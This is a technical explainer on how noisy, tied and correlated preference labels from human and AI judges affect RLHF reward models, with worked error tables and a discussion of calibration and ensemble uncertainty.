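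Ties require a different calculation. Score a vote for A as +1/2, a vote for B as −1/2 and a tie as 0, then multiply the two judges' scores. For independent judges, the product averages out to the squared margin, with each tie counting as half a vote for either side. This gives:

mean squared margin = (share of pairs where both pick the same answer − share where they pick opposite answers) / 4

Without ties, this is the same as the earlier formula.

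How ties are counted can change an agreement rate considerably. For *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024), trained experts and outside annotators labelled the same 209 pairs. The two groups gave the same label on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. On the remaining quarter, one group called a tie and the other picked a winner. The paper's figures imply that when both groups picked a winner, they agreed about 92% of the time.

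Ties were also the main source of disagreement in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), where five annotators labelled 120 pairs. In 63% of disagreements between two annotators, one called a tie and the other did not. The researchers had dropped a sixth annotator for agreeing less with the rest, which raises the measured agreement. That annotator may have been careless or may have had different taste.

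### What the experts in MultiPref disagreed about

MultiPref, a public dataset, comes close to the design described above, except that no annotator labelled the same pair twice. It has 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two experts. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that there were 227 annotators and that about 26% of their labels were ties.

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) reanalysed the individual labels and found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. Putting their 49.9% agreement rate into the formula for labels without ties gives a negative mean square, which is impossible. Two people labelling at random with the same share of ties would agree on about a third of the items, so the experts agreed more often than chance.

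Jha also compared the experts with the crowdworkers on the 2,885 items where the members of each pool agreed with one another. The two pools picked opposite winners on 9.2% of these items. Jha treats this as a minimum because these items are easier than the rest. Over the whole dataset, the rate ranges from 2.5% to 29.8%, depending on the rule for settling split votes within a pool.

This does not prove that experts and crowdworkers have different preferences. If all four judges came from a single population that splits 82 to 18 on every item, two unanimous pairs would still contradict each other about 9% of the time by chance. A better test would compare the agreement rates between two experts, between two crowdworkers, and between an expert and a crowdworker. If the two pools have the same preferences and one is just more careful, the mixed rate should fall between the other two. A mixed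 rate below both would be evidence of different preferences.

Jha also found that the pools' majority labels differed on 48% of items comparing closely matched models and 51% of items comparing the most unequal ones. The difference in quality between two models is therefore a poor guide to how clearly people will prefer one answer over the other, and pairing a strong model's answers with a weak model's may not produce wide gaps.

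### Careless mistakes, close calls and lasting differences

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) read samples of disputed pairs from MultiPref and another dataset, HelpSteer2, to find out why annotators disagreed. Answer length played a part in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, while errors in the answers played a part in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' mistakes. But you can't tell from reading a pair whether the person who chose the shorter answer always prefers short answers or would have chosen the longer one the next day.

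Agreement between people can't reveal this either. In each of the three invented datasets below, two people agree 63% of the time:

| Source of disagreement | Agreement between people | Same person, second time | Agreement on obvious pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless mistakes: all prefer A, but a quarter of their labels say B | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Close calls: each person picks A 75% of the time | 63% | 63% | Nearly 100% |
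| Lasting differences: three-quarters of people always pick A, the rest always B | 63% | 100% | Nearly 100% |

Repeated judgements separate lasting differences from the other two, and obvious pairs separate carelessness from close calls. A real dataset will contain a mixture. If the repeats are independent of the first judgements, the variance of a single label divides into three parts:

shared preference = 2 × agreement between people − 1

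lasting differences = 2 × (agreement with oneself − agreement between people)

changes within a person = 2 × (1 − agreement with oneself)

If people agree with each other 63% of the time and with themselves 80% of the time, then 26% of the variation in their choices comes from shared preferences, 34% from lasting differences between people, and 40% from each person's own inconsistency. People who remember their first choice will tend to repeat it, which makes lasting differences look larger than they are.

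There is little published data on how often people make the same choice when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two chatbot answers to their own past questions, where one answer drew on stored personal information. Three days later, ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons without seeing their earlier choices. They favoured the same answer in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called it "much better", and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had first called it "slightly better".

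This fits the idea that weak preferences are less stable, but the sample is very small. The 95% intervals are roughly 60% to 84% and 41% to 75%, and even these are too narrow because ten people supplied all the judgements. A change from "slightly better" to a tie probably also counted as a failure to repeat the choice, although it is not a reversal. Taken at face value, the overall repeat rate of 68% means that a typical person chose between two answers as if at random, with an 80% chance of picking one and a 20% chance of picking the other. None of this noise came from differences between people, since each person judged answers to their own questions.

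### Different remedies

The remedy for careless mistakes is better checking. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), annotators had to use a search engine when a comparison depended on facts, and have a language model run the code when it depended on whether a program worked. In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) look for arbitrary choices by comparing labels with a list of principles. A vote for response B is suspect if all the relevant principles favour response A, but reasonable people may choose differently when the principles conflict.

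Close calls are not mistakes, and better training for annotators will not remove them. Extra votes on a close pair make its estimated gap more accurate, but getting the direction wrong there usually does little harm. For some of these pairs, people have no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that one person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a comparison, a tie option would let such a person express indifference.

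Where people differ consistently, collecting more votes does not settle whose preferences should count. A common statistical fix gives each annotator a reliability score that multiplies the reward gap. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the statistics, notes that this score is one fixed number for all contexts. It can describe an annotator who is careless everywhere, but not one who prefers short answers about cooking and long ones about medicine.

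Some consistent differences between annotators come from ambiguity in the question rather than from their values. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean comforting. Ghafouri and colleagues note that repeated judgements cannot detect this, because each person applies their own reading consistently. Interviews with annotators can detect it, and clearer questions may help. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), agreement was 61.65% when crowdworkers gave one overall preference, but when they judged helpfulness and safety separately, it was 69% on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. With separate judgements, the developer has to decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, instead of each crowdworker doing so in their own way.

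Even with unlimited votes, a near-even split can mean that everyone finds the two answers almost equally good, or that one is much better on average but opinions vary widely. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) proves that comparisons alone cannot separate the average difference from the spread of opinions, since doubling both leaves every vote share unchanged. It also shows that adding two labels per answer, for whether it meets a low standard and whether it meets a high one, resolves the ambiguity.

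Removing inconsistent annotators can change whose preferences the data represent. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points less harmful on a 100-point scale. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of the link between inconsistency and lower ratings, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. A filter on consistency would then favour people with extreme views, whether or not they had read more carefully.

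## How often a label, a majority or a unanimous vote is wrong

With only a few labels per pair, the normal curve is a rough approximation, but the exact error rates are easy to calculate. Suppose answer A is better than answer B, and k judges from the stated population vote independently. Each votes for A with probability p = 1 / (1 + exp(−gap)). A vote for B counts as wrong even if the judge sincerely prefers B.

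### Majority votes

With an odd number of labels, the majority is wrong when more than half the votes go to B:

P(wrong majority) = sum of C(k, j) × (1 − p)^j × p^(k − j), for j from (k + 1)/2 to k

Here j is the number of votes for B, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j judges cast them.

| Reward gap | One label wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
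| 0.2 | 45% | 42.5% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| 1 | 27% | 18% | 12% |
| 2 | 12% | 3.9% | 1.4% |

Going from one label to a majority of five cuts the error rate by a factor of about eight at a gap of 2, but only by about a tenth at a gap of 0.2. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) gives the variance of the vote share as p(1 − p)/k, where p is the probability that a label is correct and k is the number of labels. For five labels at a gap of 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.22, more than four times the 0.05 by which the expected share of correct votes exceeds one half. Getting the majority's error rate below 5% takes three labels at a gap of 2 and about 270 at a gap of 0.2.

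The table assumes all judges are equally reliable. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) extends the formula to two groups of annotators with different error rates. Suppose two of three judges are careful and the third tosses a coin. The careful judges decide the vote when they agree, and the third judge's coin toss decides it when they don't. The majority is then wrong exactly as often as a single careful judge, whatever the reward gap.

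### Unanimous votes

A developer may keep only the pairs on which every judge agrees, treating unanimity as a sign of confidence. All k judges vote for A with probability p^k and for B with probability (1 − p)^k. The share of unanimous votes that are wrong is therefore

(1 − p)^k / [p^k + (1 − p)^k] = 1 / (1 + exp(k × gap))

The two sides are equal because the odds for A, p/(1 − p), are exp(gap). So five agreeing labels at a gap of 0.2 are as reliable as one label at a gap of 1.

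| Reward gap | Three labels agree | Wrong when three agree | Five labels agree | Wrong when five agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26% | 35% | 6.9% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 29% | 18% | 10% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 41% | 4.7% | 21% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 69% | 0.25% | 53% | 0.005% |

At a reward gap of 0.2, true support for A is 55%, but a unanimous vote for A shows 100%. The apparent margin over an even split is 0.5, ten times the true margin of 0.05. With three labels, 35% of unanimous votes go to B, and the estimated margin is then just as large but has the wrong sign.

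Even a statistically significant vote can be wrong. A unanimous vote needs at least six labels to pass the usual 5% test, and at a reward gap of 0.2, 23% of unanimous six-label votes are wrong.

For split votes, the same derivation gives an error rate of 1 / (1 + exp(lead × gap)), where the lead is the winner's votes minus the loser's. A 2-to-1 vote is no more reliable than a single label. A 13-to-10 vote is as reliable as a 3-to-0 vote if the gap is known. If the gap is unknown, the unanimous vote is better evidence because it suggests that the gap is wide.

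*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a paper on grammar correction, had three language models judge each pair and four people then judge 100 of the pairs. Where the people reached a consensus, it matched 77.4% of the models' unanimous votes and 57.9% of their two-to-one votes. If all pairs had the same reward gap and the errors were independent, 57.9% for split votes would imply about 72% for unanimous ones. The observed 77.4% is close to that, but each percentage rests on at most 50 pairs.

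### Random flips

So far, the chance of a wrong label has depended only on the gap, but some mistakes, such as pressing the wrong button, can happen on any pair. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which people compared short video clips, therefore assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Half of those answers are right by luck, so this is the same as flipping a random 5% of the labels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) instead estimates the share of random answers from data, and notes that the earlier paper did not explain its choice of 10%.

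Random label flips shrink all preference margins by the same proportion. If 10% of labels flip, each margin shrinks by a fifth. The table shows how this changes the error rates.

| Reward gap | One label wrong | Majority of three wrong | Wrong when three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% → 46% | 42.5% → 44% | 35% → 38% |
| 0.5 | 38% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 18% → 23% |
| 1 | 27% → 32% | 18% → 24% | 4.7% → 8.9% |
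| 2 | 12% → 20% | 3.9% → 10% | 0.25% → 1.4% |

Flips hardly matter for near-ties, where labels are already close to coin tosses. They do most of their damage on easy pairs.

Experiments often simulate only one kind of noise. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested learning methods for simulated robots with several artificial teachers. One chose between two clips according to the Bradley-Terry formula. Another chose the better clip but had 10% of its answers flipped. A majority of five labels from the flipping teacher would be wrong less than 1% of the time, even on the closest pair. Under Bradley-Terry, a majority of five would be wrong 41% of the time at a reward gap of 0.2. An experiment that only flips labels at a fixed rate will therefore greatly overstate how well repeated labels work on near-ties.

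Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, object to assuming a fixed flip rate because annotators' error rates probably vary with the material. They predict each pair's flip rate from features such as answer length. If the rate for a pair is above 50%, most labels favour the worse answer.

Training can also treat the two kinds of noise differently. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, distinguish flipped labels, which training should reverse, from near-ties, which should not push the model strongly in either direction. Lee and colleagues found some support for treating near-ties this way. On a difficult task with a four-legged robot, a teacher that labeled nearly equal clips as ties was more useful than one that always picked the better clip.

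### Labels that share a bias

The formulas for majorities and unanimity multiply the judges' probabilities together, which is valid only if the judges' mistakes on a pair are independent. Suppose that 5% of pairs contain a cue, such as a confident tone, that makes every judge choose the same answer, and that the cue favours the worse answer in half of those pairs. The table gives the share of unanimous votes that are wrong.

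| Agreeing labels | Gap 0.2, independent | Gap 0.2, with cue | Gap 2, independent | Gap 2, with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 35% | 38% | 0.25% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 27% | 37% | 0.005% | 4.5% |
| 10 | 12% | 48% | Almost 0% | 7.9% |

When some pairs have the cue, ten agreeing labels are less trustworthy than three. Judges always agree on pairs with the cue, but ten independent judges seldom all agree on a pair without it. As the number of judges rises, pairs with the cue therefore make up a larger share of the unanimous pairs.

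*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes the same effect in police line-ups. It assumes that 1% of line-ups are so biased that a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the odds of guilt start out even, no number of unanimous witnesses raises the probability of guilt to 95%. After the first few witnesses, each additional one who agrees lowers it.

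AI judges share many of their mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, built a panel of ten judges from five freely downloadable models with two prompts each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21. A standard formula converts this into an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × correlation)

This panel had 3.5 effective votes. Three stronger models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they had only 1.4 effective votes. All three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The number of effective votes describes the variance of the average vote, and Hossain and colleagues warn that it does not predict how often the majority is right.

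*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how often unanimous votes were right. Nine models judged whether one sentence followed from another, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy, about 68%, would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed.

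Judges' errors can be correlated without a shared bias, because even independent judges all make more mistakes on near-ties than on easy pairs. In a dataset with equal numbers of pairs at gaps of 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2, this alone would produce a correlation of about 0.07. However, differences in difficulty explained only 7% to 14% of the shortfall in Kohli's panel, measured by comparing its majority votes with those of simulated independent judges. When Hossain and colleagues adjusted for difficulty, the correlation among the stronger models barely changed on their main test set. But they measured difficulty by the weaker models' errors, which may miss what makes a pair hard for a stronger model.

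The order of the answers can also cause shared errors. The three AI judges that Jha tested reversed their choice on 24% to 45% of items when the two answers were swapped. If judges favour the same position and all see the answers in the same order, they can agree because of position rather than quality.

### The share of wrong labels in a dataset

A dataset's share of wrong labels is the average error rate over all its pairs. The table shows three invented datasets with independent judges. In the first, 70% of pairs have a gap of 0.2, and each of the other three gaps accounts for 10%. The second has equal numbers of pairs at each of the four gaps. In the third, 70% of pairs have a gap of 2.

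| Dataset | One label wrong | One label wrong, with 10% flips | Majority of three wrong | Wrong when three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly near-ties | 39% | 41% | 35% | 22% |
| Equal mix | 30% | 34% | 24% | 10% |
| Mostly wide gaps | 19% | 25% | 12% | 3.1% |

The mix of reward gaps affects the error rate more than flipped labels do. Raising the share of near-ties from 10% to 70% doubles the share of wrong labels, even though the judges are just as careful. Flipping 10% of labels adds 2 to 6 percentage points to the error rate.

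Keeping only pairs with unanimous labels removes many near-ties, but those that remain account for most of the errors. In the equal mix, pairs with a gap of 0.2 make up 16% of the pairs on which all three labels agree, and 55% of those on which all three are wrong. With five labels, they make up 8% of the unanimous pairs and 67% of those on which all five are wrong.

If a developer chose answers by a single label in the equal mix, near-ties would account for 37% of the mistakes but only 11% of the lost reward. Flipping 10% of the labels, by contrast, raises the number of mistakes by 13% but the lost reward by 27%, because most of the added loss comes from pairs with a gap of 2.

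Sun and colleagues calculated the share of correct labels when reward gaps follow a normal curve centred on zero. Their results imply that 33% of labels are wrong when the gaps have a standard deviation of 1, 27% at 1.4, 22% at 2, and 16% at 3.2. They present these figures in terms of the variance of each answer's reward, but the numbers match the variance of the gap, which is twice as large. They also prove that, under fairly general conditions, comparing answers to different prompts gives wider gaps and more correct labels. This does not help judges distinguish between two answers to the same prompt, which is what GRPO requires.

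Estimates for real datasets depend heavily on the method. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF. In about 25% of pairs, the rejected answer had the higher average score. GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 96% of the pairs where the chosen answer outscored the rejected one by the most, 54% of those where the average scores were nearly equal, and 16% of those where the rejected answer outscored the chosen one by the most.

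The 25% figure could arise without careless labelling. Anthropic's 63% agreement rate corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.4 in reward differences. At that spread, gap-dependent noise alone would make 27% of labels wrong. The ten models were trained on the labels they were used to check, so they may have reproduced some of the annotators' biases.

In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used an automatic tool for finding label errors, which flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, both human-labelled datasets, but only 6% of UltraFeedback and 1.4% of PKU-SafeRLHF. They treat each answer as a separate sample, so a good answer that lost to a slightly better one can look mislabelled. A flagged answer is therefore weak evidence that the label favours the worse answer.

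Removing ties can make a dataset look cleaner than it is. In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), which compares pairs of models, ties were more common where the preference margin was small (correlation −0.575). Without the ties, a tenth of the pairs had margins below 0.133. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side lowered that cut-off to 0.105.

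## Testing a reward model for confident mistakes

Unlike a majority vote, which uses only the labels on one pair, a reward model learns from the whole dataset, so it can predict the reward gap between two answers that nobody has compared. Suppose 400 pairs of medical answers differ mainly in whether they mention side effects, and each pair has one unreliable label. Together, the 400 labels are enough to estimate the reward for mentioning side effects with a standard error of about 0.1, and the model can apply that estimate to any new medical answer.

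Pooling also spreads mistakes. If mentioning side effects is really worth 0.1 and the reward model has learned −0.05, it will misrank every pair that differs only in this respect. Scoring the answers again does not help, because the reward model gives the same text the same score. During training, the same mistake will recur whenever the language model writes a similar answer.

### The standard error of a predicted gap

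The error is easiest to calculate for a linear reward model, whose score is a weighted sum of d features of the answer, such as the activations in a language model's last layer. To predict the gap between two answers, the model multiplies the difference in each feature by that feature's weight and adds the results. Fitting the weights with the Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression without an intercept.

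The information matrix adds up what the labelled pairs reveal about the weights. Let x be the column of feature differences for a training pair and p the chance that a judge prefers its first answer. Then:

information matrix = sum over training pairs of p(1 − p) × x xᵀ

For a new pair with feature differences x₀:

standard error of the predicted gap = √(x₀ᵀ × inverse of the information matrix × x₀)

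*RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating a reward model's uncertainty, uses the same matrix with an extra term for a penalty on large weights.

If the true gaps are small, p(1 − p) is close to 1/4. Now scale the features so that their differences are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. With n training pairs, each weight has an error variance of 4/n. The predicted gap combines the errors in d weights, each multiplied by a feature difference whose square averages 1, so its variance is 4d/n and

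standard error ≈ √(4d/n)

With 1,000 features and 10,000 pairs, this is 0.63. The table compares the resulting sign errors with those of a single label. The last column is for unfamiliar answers, whose feature differences are twice as large as those in the training data.

| Reward gap | One label wrong | Predicted gap wrong | Predicted gap wrong, unfamiliar answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 45% | 38% | 44% |
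| 0.5 | 38% | 21% | 35% |
| 1 | 27% | 6% | 21% |
| 2 | 12% | 0.08% | 6% |

Near an even split, k votes on one pair give a standard error of 2/√k. The model's prediction for a pair is therefore as precise as n/d votes on that pair, or ten in this example, even if nobody has labelled it. A developer can solve the formula for n to plan the size of a dataset.

Any one fitted model gets the sign wrong for about 38% of the pairs with a gap of 0.2, and it gets the same pairs wrong every time it scores them. The sign is wrong more often for unfamiliar answers because the standard error grows in proportion to the feature differences. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such answers, since it moves the language model away from the text that the judges saw.

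The approximation slightly understates the standard error when the training data contain pairs with wide reward gaps. Judges nearly always agree on those pairs, so each label provides less information. At the spread of gaps implied by Anthropic's 63% agreement rate, p(1 − p) averages about 0.185, and the standard error rises from 0.63 to 0.74.

### What fails for deep networks

Most reward models are deep networks, and developers usually adjust many or all of their weights, so the formula has no obvious value for d. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) fitted final layers of 2,048 weights to about 50,000 pairs, for which the formula gives a standard error of 0.40. But they had already trained the rest of the network on the same pairs. The features therefore contain errors from the same labels, which the formula doesn't include.

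The linear calculation also assumes that some set of weights reproduces the true rewards. If the features do not record whether a drug dose is correct, more labels will make the weights more precise but will not help the model detect wrong doses. A deep network can also fit the same data well in many ways, and the fit it reaches depends on its random starting weights, the order of the pairs and when training stops.

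Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove bounds on the reward lost by choosing the highest-scoring answer, without assuming linearity. The bounds depend on the network's width and depth, the number of inputs, the smoothness of the true reward, and how clearly people prefer the best answer.

Luo and colleagues' guarantee improves slowly with more data. For a reward with ten inputs and a smoothness of 2 on their scale, halving the bound takes about 128 times as many pairs when preferences are as clear as possible, and about two million times as many with no assumption about clarity. In the linear model, halving the standard error takes four times as many pairs. Luo and colleagues' bounds cover the worst case, and they don't give developers a standard error. Real networks may learn much faster than the bounds imply.

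### Why fitted gaps are too large

Even a correctly specified linear model can exaggerate reward gaps. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated regressions with 4,000 cases and 800 features. The fitted weights were about 1.5 times too large on average, even though textbooks treat five or ten cases per feature as reasonably safe.

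This exaggeration comes from overfitting, whereas the exaggeration in design analysis comes from selecting large estimates. With many weights to adjust, the regression can fit some of the random votes along with the real pattern. The training labels then look more predictable than they are, so the loss favours larger gaps.

The fitted weights also varied more than the classical formula predicts. For features that had no effect, their standard deviation was about 4.75 rather than 2.66. The standard errors from ordinary software were too small. A test at the 5% level found a significant effect for such a feature 10.8% of the time, and a test at the 0.1% level did so 0.6% of the time. Confidence intervals from the information matrix will therefore produce too many confident mistakes when there are many features.

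Sur and Candès studied the same regression as a linear Bradley-Terry model, so their figures can be converted into reward gaps, although they did not study reward models themselves. The true gaps in their simulations have a standard deviation of 2.2. The predicted gap is 1.5 times the true gap plus a random error with a standard deviation of about 2.1. About 18% of predicted gaps have the wrong sign, compared with 16% under the classical formula. The inflation does more harm to the sizes of the predicted gaps than to their signs. A predicted gap of 4 implies that 98% of judges prefer the first answer, but on average only about 82% would.

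Zhao, Sur and Candès (2022), in *The asymptotic distribution of the MLE in high-dimensional logistic models*, prove that the inflation and the extra spread also occur when the features are correlated, provided they follow a normal distribution. The regression has no finite solution when there are too many features per case, and Candès and Sur (2020), in *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate*, locate a sharp boundary beyond which this happens. The model can then rank every training pair correctly, and the loss keeps falling as the gaps grow, just as it does for a single pair with one vote.

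Deep reward models often have far more weights than training pairs, so they can be beyond any such boundary. Developers keep the gaps finite by penalising large weights or stopping training early. Banerjee and colleagues stopped the first stage of training when the loss reached 0.3, and *RewardUQ* went through its training data only once. Stopping early can leave the gaps too small, so developers have to measure the size of the gaps using new labels.

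### Checking the size of predicted gaps

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the judges' votes. To check this, the developer sets aside some prompts before training, gets labels for pairs of answers to them, and groups the pairs by predicted gap. Among pairs with a predicted gap of about 2, about 88% of the labels should favour the answer with the higher score. If only 75% do, the votes imply a gap of 1.1, and the model's gaps are about 1.8 times as large as they should be.

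One label per pair is enough for this check because each group contains many pairs. The expected calibration error summarises the result as the average difference between the predicted probability and the observed share of votes, weighted by the number of pairs in each group. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, since a 70% chance for the first answer is also a 30% chance for the second. In its tests the error was usually below 0.10, or ten percentage points.

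A reward model can be well calibrated without getting the signs right. If answers appear in random order, a model that predicts 50% for every pair is perfectly calibrated but doesn't show which answer is better. The smaller models in *RewardUQ* came closer to this, with many predictions near 50%.

Grouping pairs by predicted gap also shows at which gap sizes most mistakes occur. In *CAMEL*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose between two answers and measured the log-odds of its choice. Accuracy rose steeply with the log-odds, and most errors were in choices with low log-odds.

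Some mistakes were still very confident. In Zhu and colleagues' main system, the model reconsidered its choice only if the log-odds were below 5, which corresponds to odds of about 148 to 1. The system's average accuracy on three benchmarks was 81.1%. Accuracy rose to 82.9% when the model reconsidered every choice, which implies that at least 1.8% of all first choices were wrong despite log-odds of 5 or more. If the log-odds were calibrated, fewer than 0.7% would be wrong at that level of confidence.

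### Training the model several times

Calibration describes the average pair in a group. The developer can find out how uncertain a particular reward gap is by training the model several times and comparing the predictions. The result depends on what changes between runs.

Changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the pairs, measures the randomness of training but not of the labels. In the linear example, every seed leads to the same weights, so the models would agree on every pair, including the 38% of pairs with a gap of 0.2 that they all get wrong.

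Each run must use a different sample of the data to capture label noise. In a bootstrap, the developer draws prompts at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original dataset. All the pairs for a prompt should stay together, because they often share answers. The standard deviation of a predicted gap across the runs then estimates its standard error. Each sample leaves out about 37% of the prompts, so the retrained models may exaggerate gaps more than the original model does.

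Another option is to divide the prompts into separate parts and train one model on each. With five parts, each model has a fifth of the data, so in the linear case its standard error is about 2.2 times that of a model trained on everything. Dividing the spread between the five models by 2.2 therefore gives an estimate of the full model's standard error. A spread estimated from only five runs is typically off by about 35%, so it makes sense to average over many similar pairs.

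The comparison should use the gaps between preferred and rejected answers' scores rather than the scores themselves, because adding a constant to every score has no effect on training. Banerjee and colleagues compared both for ten final layers that shared one frozen network and the same training data. For the preferred answers in four benchmark sets, the variance of the ten scores was mostly between 3 and 14. The gaps also varied widely, so the layers' scores did not differ only by a constant. Each layer trained for only half a pass over the data, so some of the variation may come from the random starting weights.

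Next, the developer groups the test pairs by the reward gap predicted by the model that will be used in training, and counts how often the retrained models disagree about the gap's sign. Whenever two models disagree, one of them is wrong, so their average error rate is at least half the disagreement rate. If they disagree on 30% of pairs with predicted gaps below 0.5, at least 15% of their predictions for those pairs are wrong. If the errors are independent and all the pairs are equally hard, an error rate of q produces disagreement on 2q(1 − q) of the pairs, so 30% disagreement implies an error rate of 18%. Any mistakes that the models share add to this rate.

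### Confident and false

*RewardUQ* combines accuracy and uncertainty by sorting test pairs into four classes. The reward model gives each answer a score with a confidence interval. Its prediction is true if the preferred answer has the higher score, and confident if the two intervals don't overlap. The confident false rate is the share of all test pairs that are both confident and false. *RewardUQ* illustrates the classes with invented counts for two models:

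| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Confident and true | 40 | 48 |
| Unconfident and true | 60 | 52 |
| Confident and false | 2 | 10 |
| Unconfident and false | 8 | 0 |
| Accuracy | 91% | 91% |
| Confident false rate | 1.8% | 9.1% |
| Share of confident predictions that are false | 4.8% | 17% |

Ordinary accuracy does not distinguish these models, although the second makes five times as many confident mistakes. The last row corresponds to the Type S error rate, because it counts only predictions that pass a threshold. A developer needs both of the last two rows, because a model that is rarely confident has a low confident false rate even if many of its confident predictions are wrong.

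Subtracting confident false predictions from confident true ones also doesn't distinguish the two models, since both get 38. *RewardUQ* therefore ranks models by a weighted score that takes accuracy into account, which is 0.33 for the first model and 0.14 for the second.

The study compares four ways of estimating uncertainty. The first trains 20 small networks on top of a fixed language model, and the second trains eight lightweight adapters that change the language model itself. The third takes a model trained with DPO, switches off random parts of it 20 times, and records how the implied rewards change. The fourth is a linear model that uses the information matrix. The training sets ranged from about 62,000 to 273,000 pairs. The test set was RewardBench, a public benchmark covering chat, safety and reasoning.

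No method was best in every case. The starting model mattered more than the method. Networks already trained as reward models did better than general-purpose ones, especially with the linear method, which cannot improve the features it receives.

The appendix of *RewardUQ* plots the confident false rates by method, dataset and model size, but does not list the values. As models get larger, the confident false rate falls more slowly than the confident true rate rises. *RewardUQ* attributes the diminishing gains in its ranking score to overconfidence in larger models. A developer who moves to a larger reward model should therefore measure confident mistakes again, even if accuracy has improved.

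These rates are hard to compare between methods because the intervals have different widths. The interval extends two standard deviations either side of the score for the 20 small networks, but only half of one for the linear model. If the errors in the two scores are independent and equally large, the intervals separate at a gap of 2.8 standard errors of the gap for the networks and 0.7 for the linear model. For a true gap of half a standard error, 4% of confident predictions would be wrong with the first cut-off and 21% with the second. *RewardUQ* also leaves out the factor p(1 − p) to save computation, which at least halves the linear model's standard error and so makes its intervals narrower still.

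Comparing separate intervals for each answer's score can also be misleading. Similar answers share many features, so the errors in their scores partly cancel when one score is subtracted from the other. The intervals may therefore overlap even when the model estimates the gap precisely. Calculating the standard error of the gap directly avoids this, and a fixed cut-off, such as 1.96 standard errors, makes the confident false rates of different models comparable.

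### When the models agree on a mistake

In October 2026, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg tested how well disagreement between preference models predicts mistakes (*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*). They trained five preference models from the same small language model, each on about 10,000 pairs with its own set of prompts. The models predicted preferences for 37,614 new pairs, and the researchers ranked the pairs by the variance of the five predicted probabilities. The average of the five predictions was right for 92.0% of pairs in the tenth with the least variance and 59.4% of pairs in the tenth with the most.

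Disagreement helps identify mistakes but misses many of them. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) was 0.670, meaning that a randomly chosen mistake had a higher variance than a randomly chosen correct prediction 67% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect measure would score 1. The tenth of pairs with the highest variance contained only about a sixth of the mistakes, and even in the tenth with the lowest variance, 8% of predictions were wrong.

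Ranking pairs by how close the average prediction was to 50% is simpler than ranking them by variance, and it worked better. It gave an AUROC of 0.707, and 47.5% of the predictions in the top tenth were wrong, compared with 40.6% for variance. Part of the apparent value of variance may also come from closeness to 50%. Models that differ by a fixed amount in log-odds differ about 5.5 times as much in probability near an even split as they do near a predicted gap of 3, so variance in probability picks out close pairs as well as unfamiliar ones. To separate the two, a developer can compare how much the models disagree in log-odds on pairs with similar predicted gaps.

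Mistakes on close pairs do little harm, so Formenti and colleagues also counted mistakes on pairs with a clear preference. They had a language model write 1,600 pairs of answers and asked the AI judge that supplied their labels about each pair 11 times. They then flagged the pairs with high variance. Of all the pairs, 4.4% were both flagged and wrong, and 2.6% were flagged, wrong, and had a judge's preference stronger than 80 to 20. But the five models got 34.3% of all the pairs wrong, so the flag covered only about one in eight mistakes.

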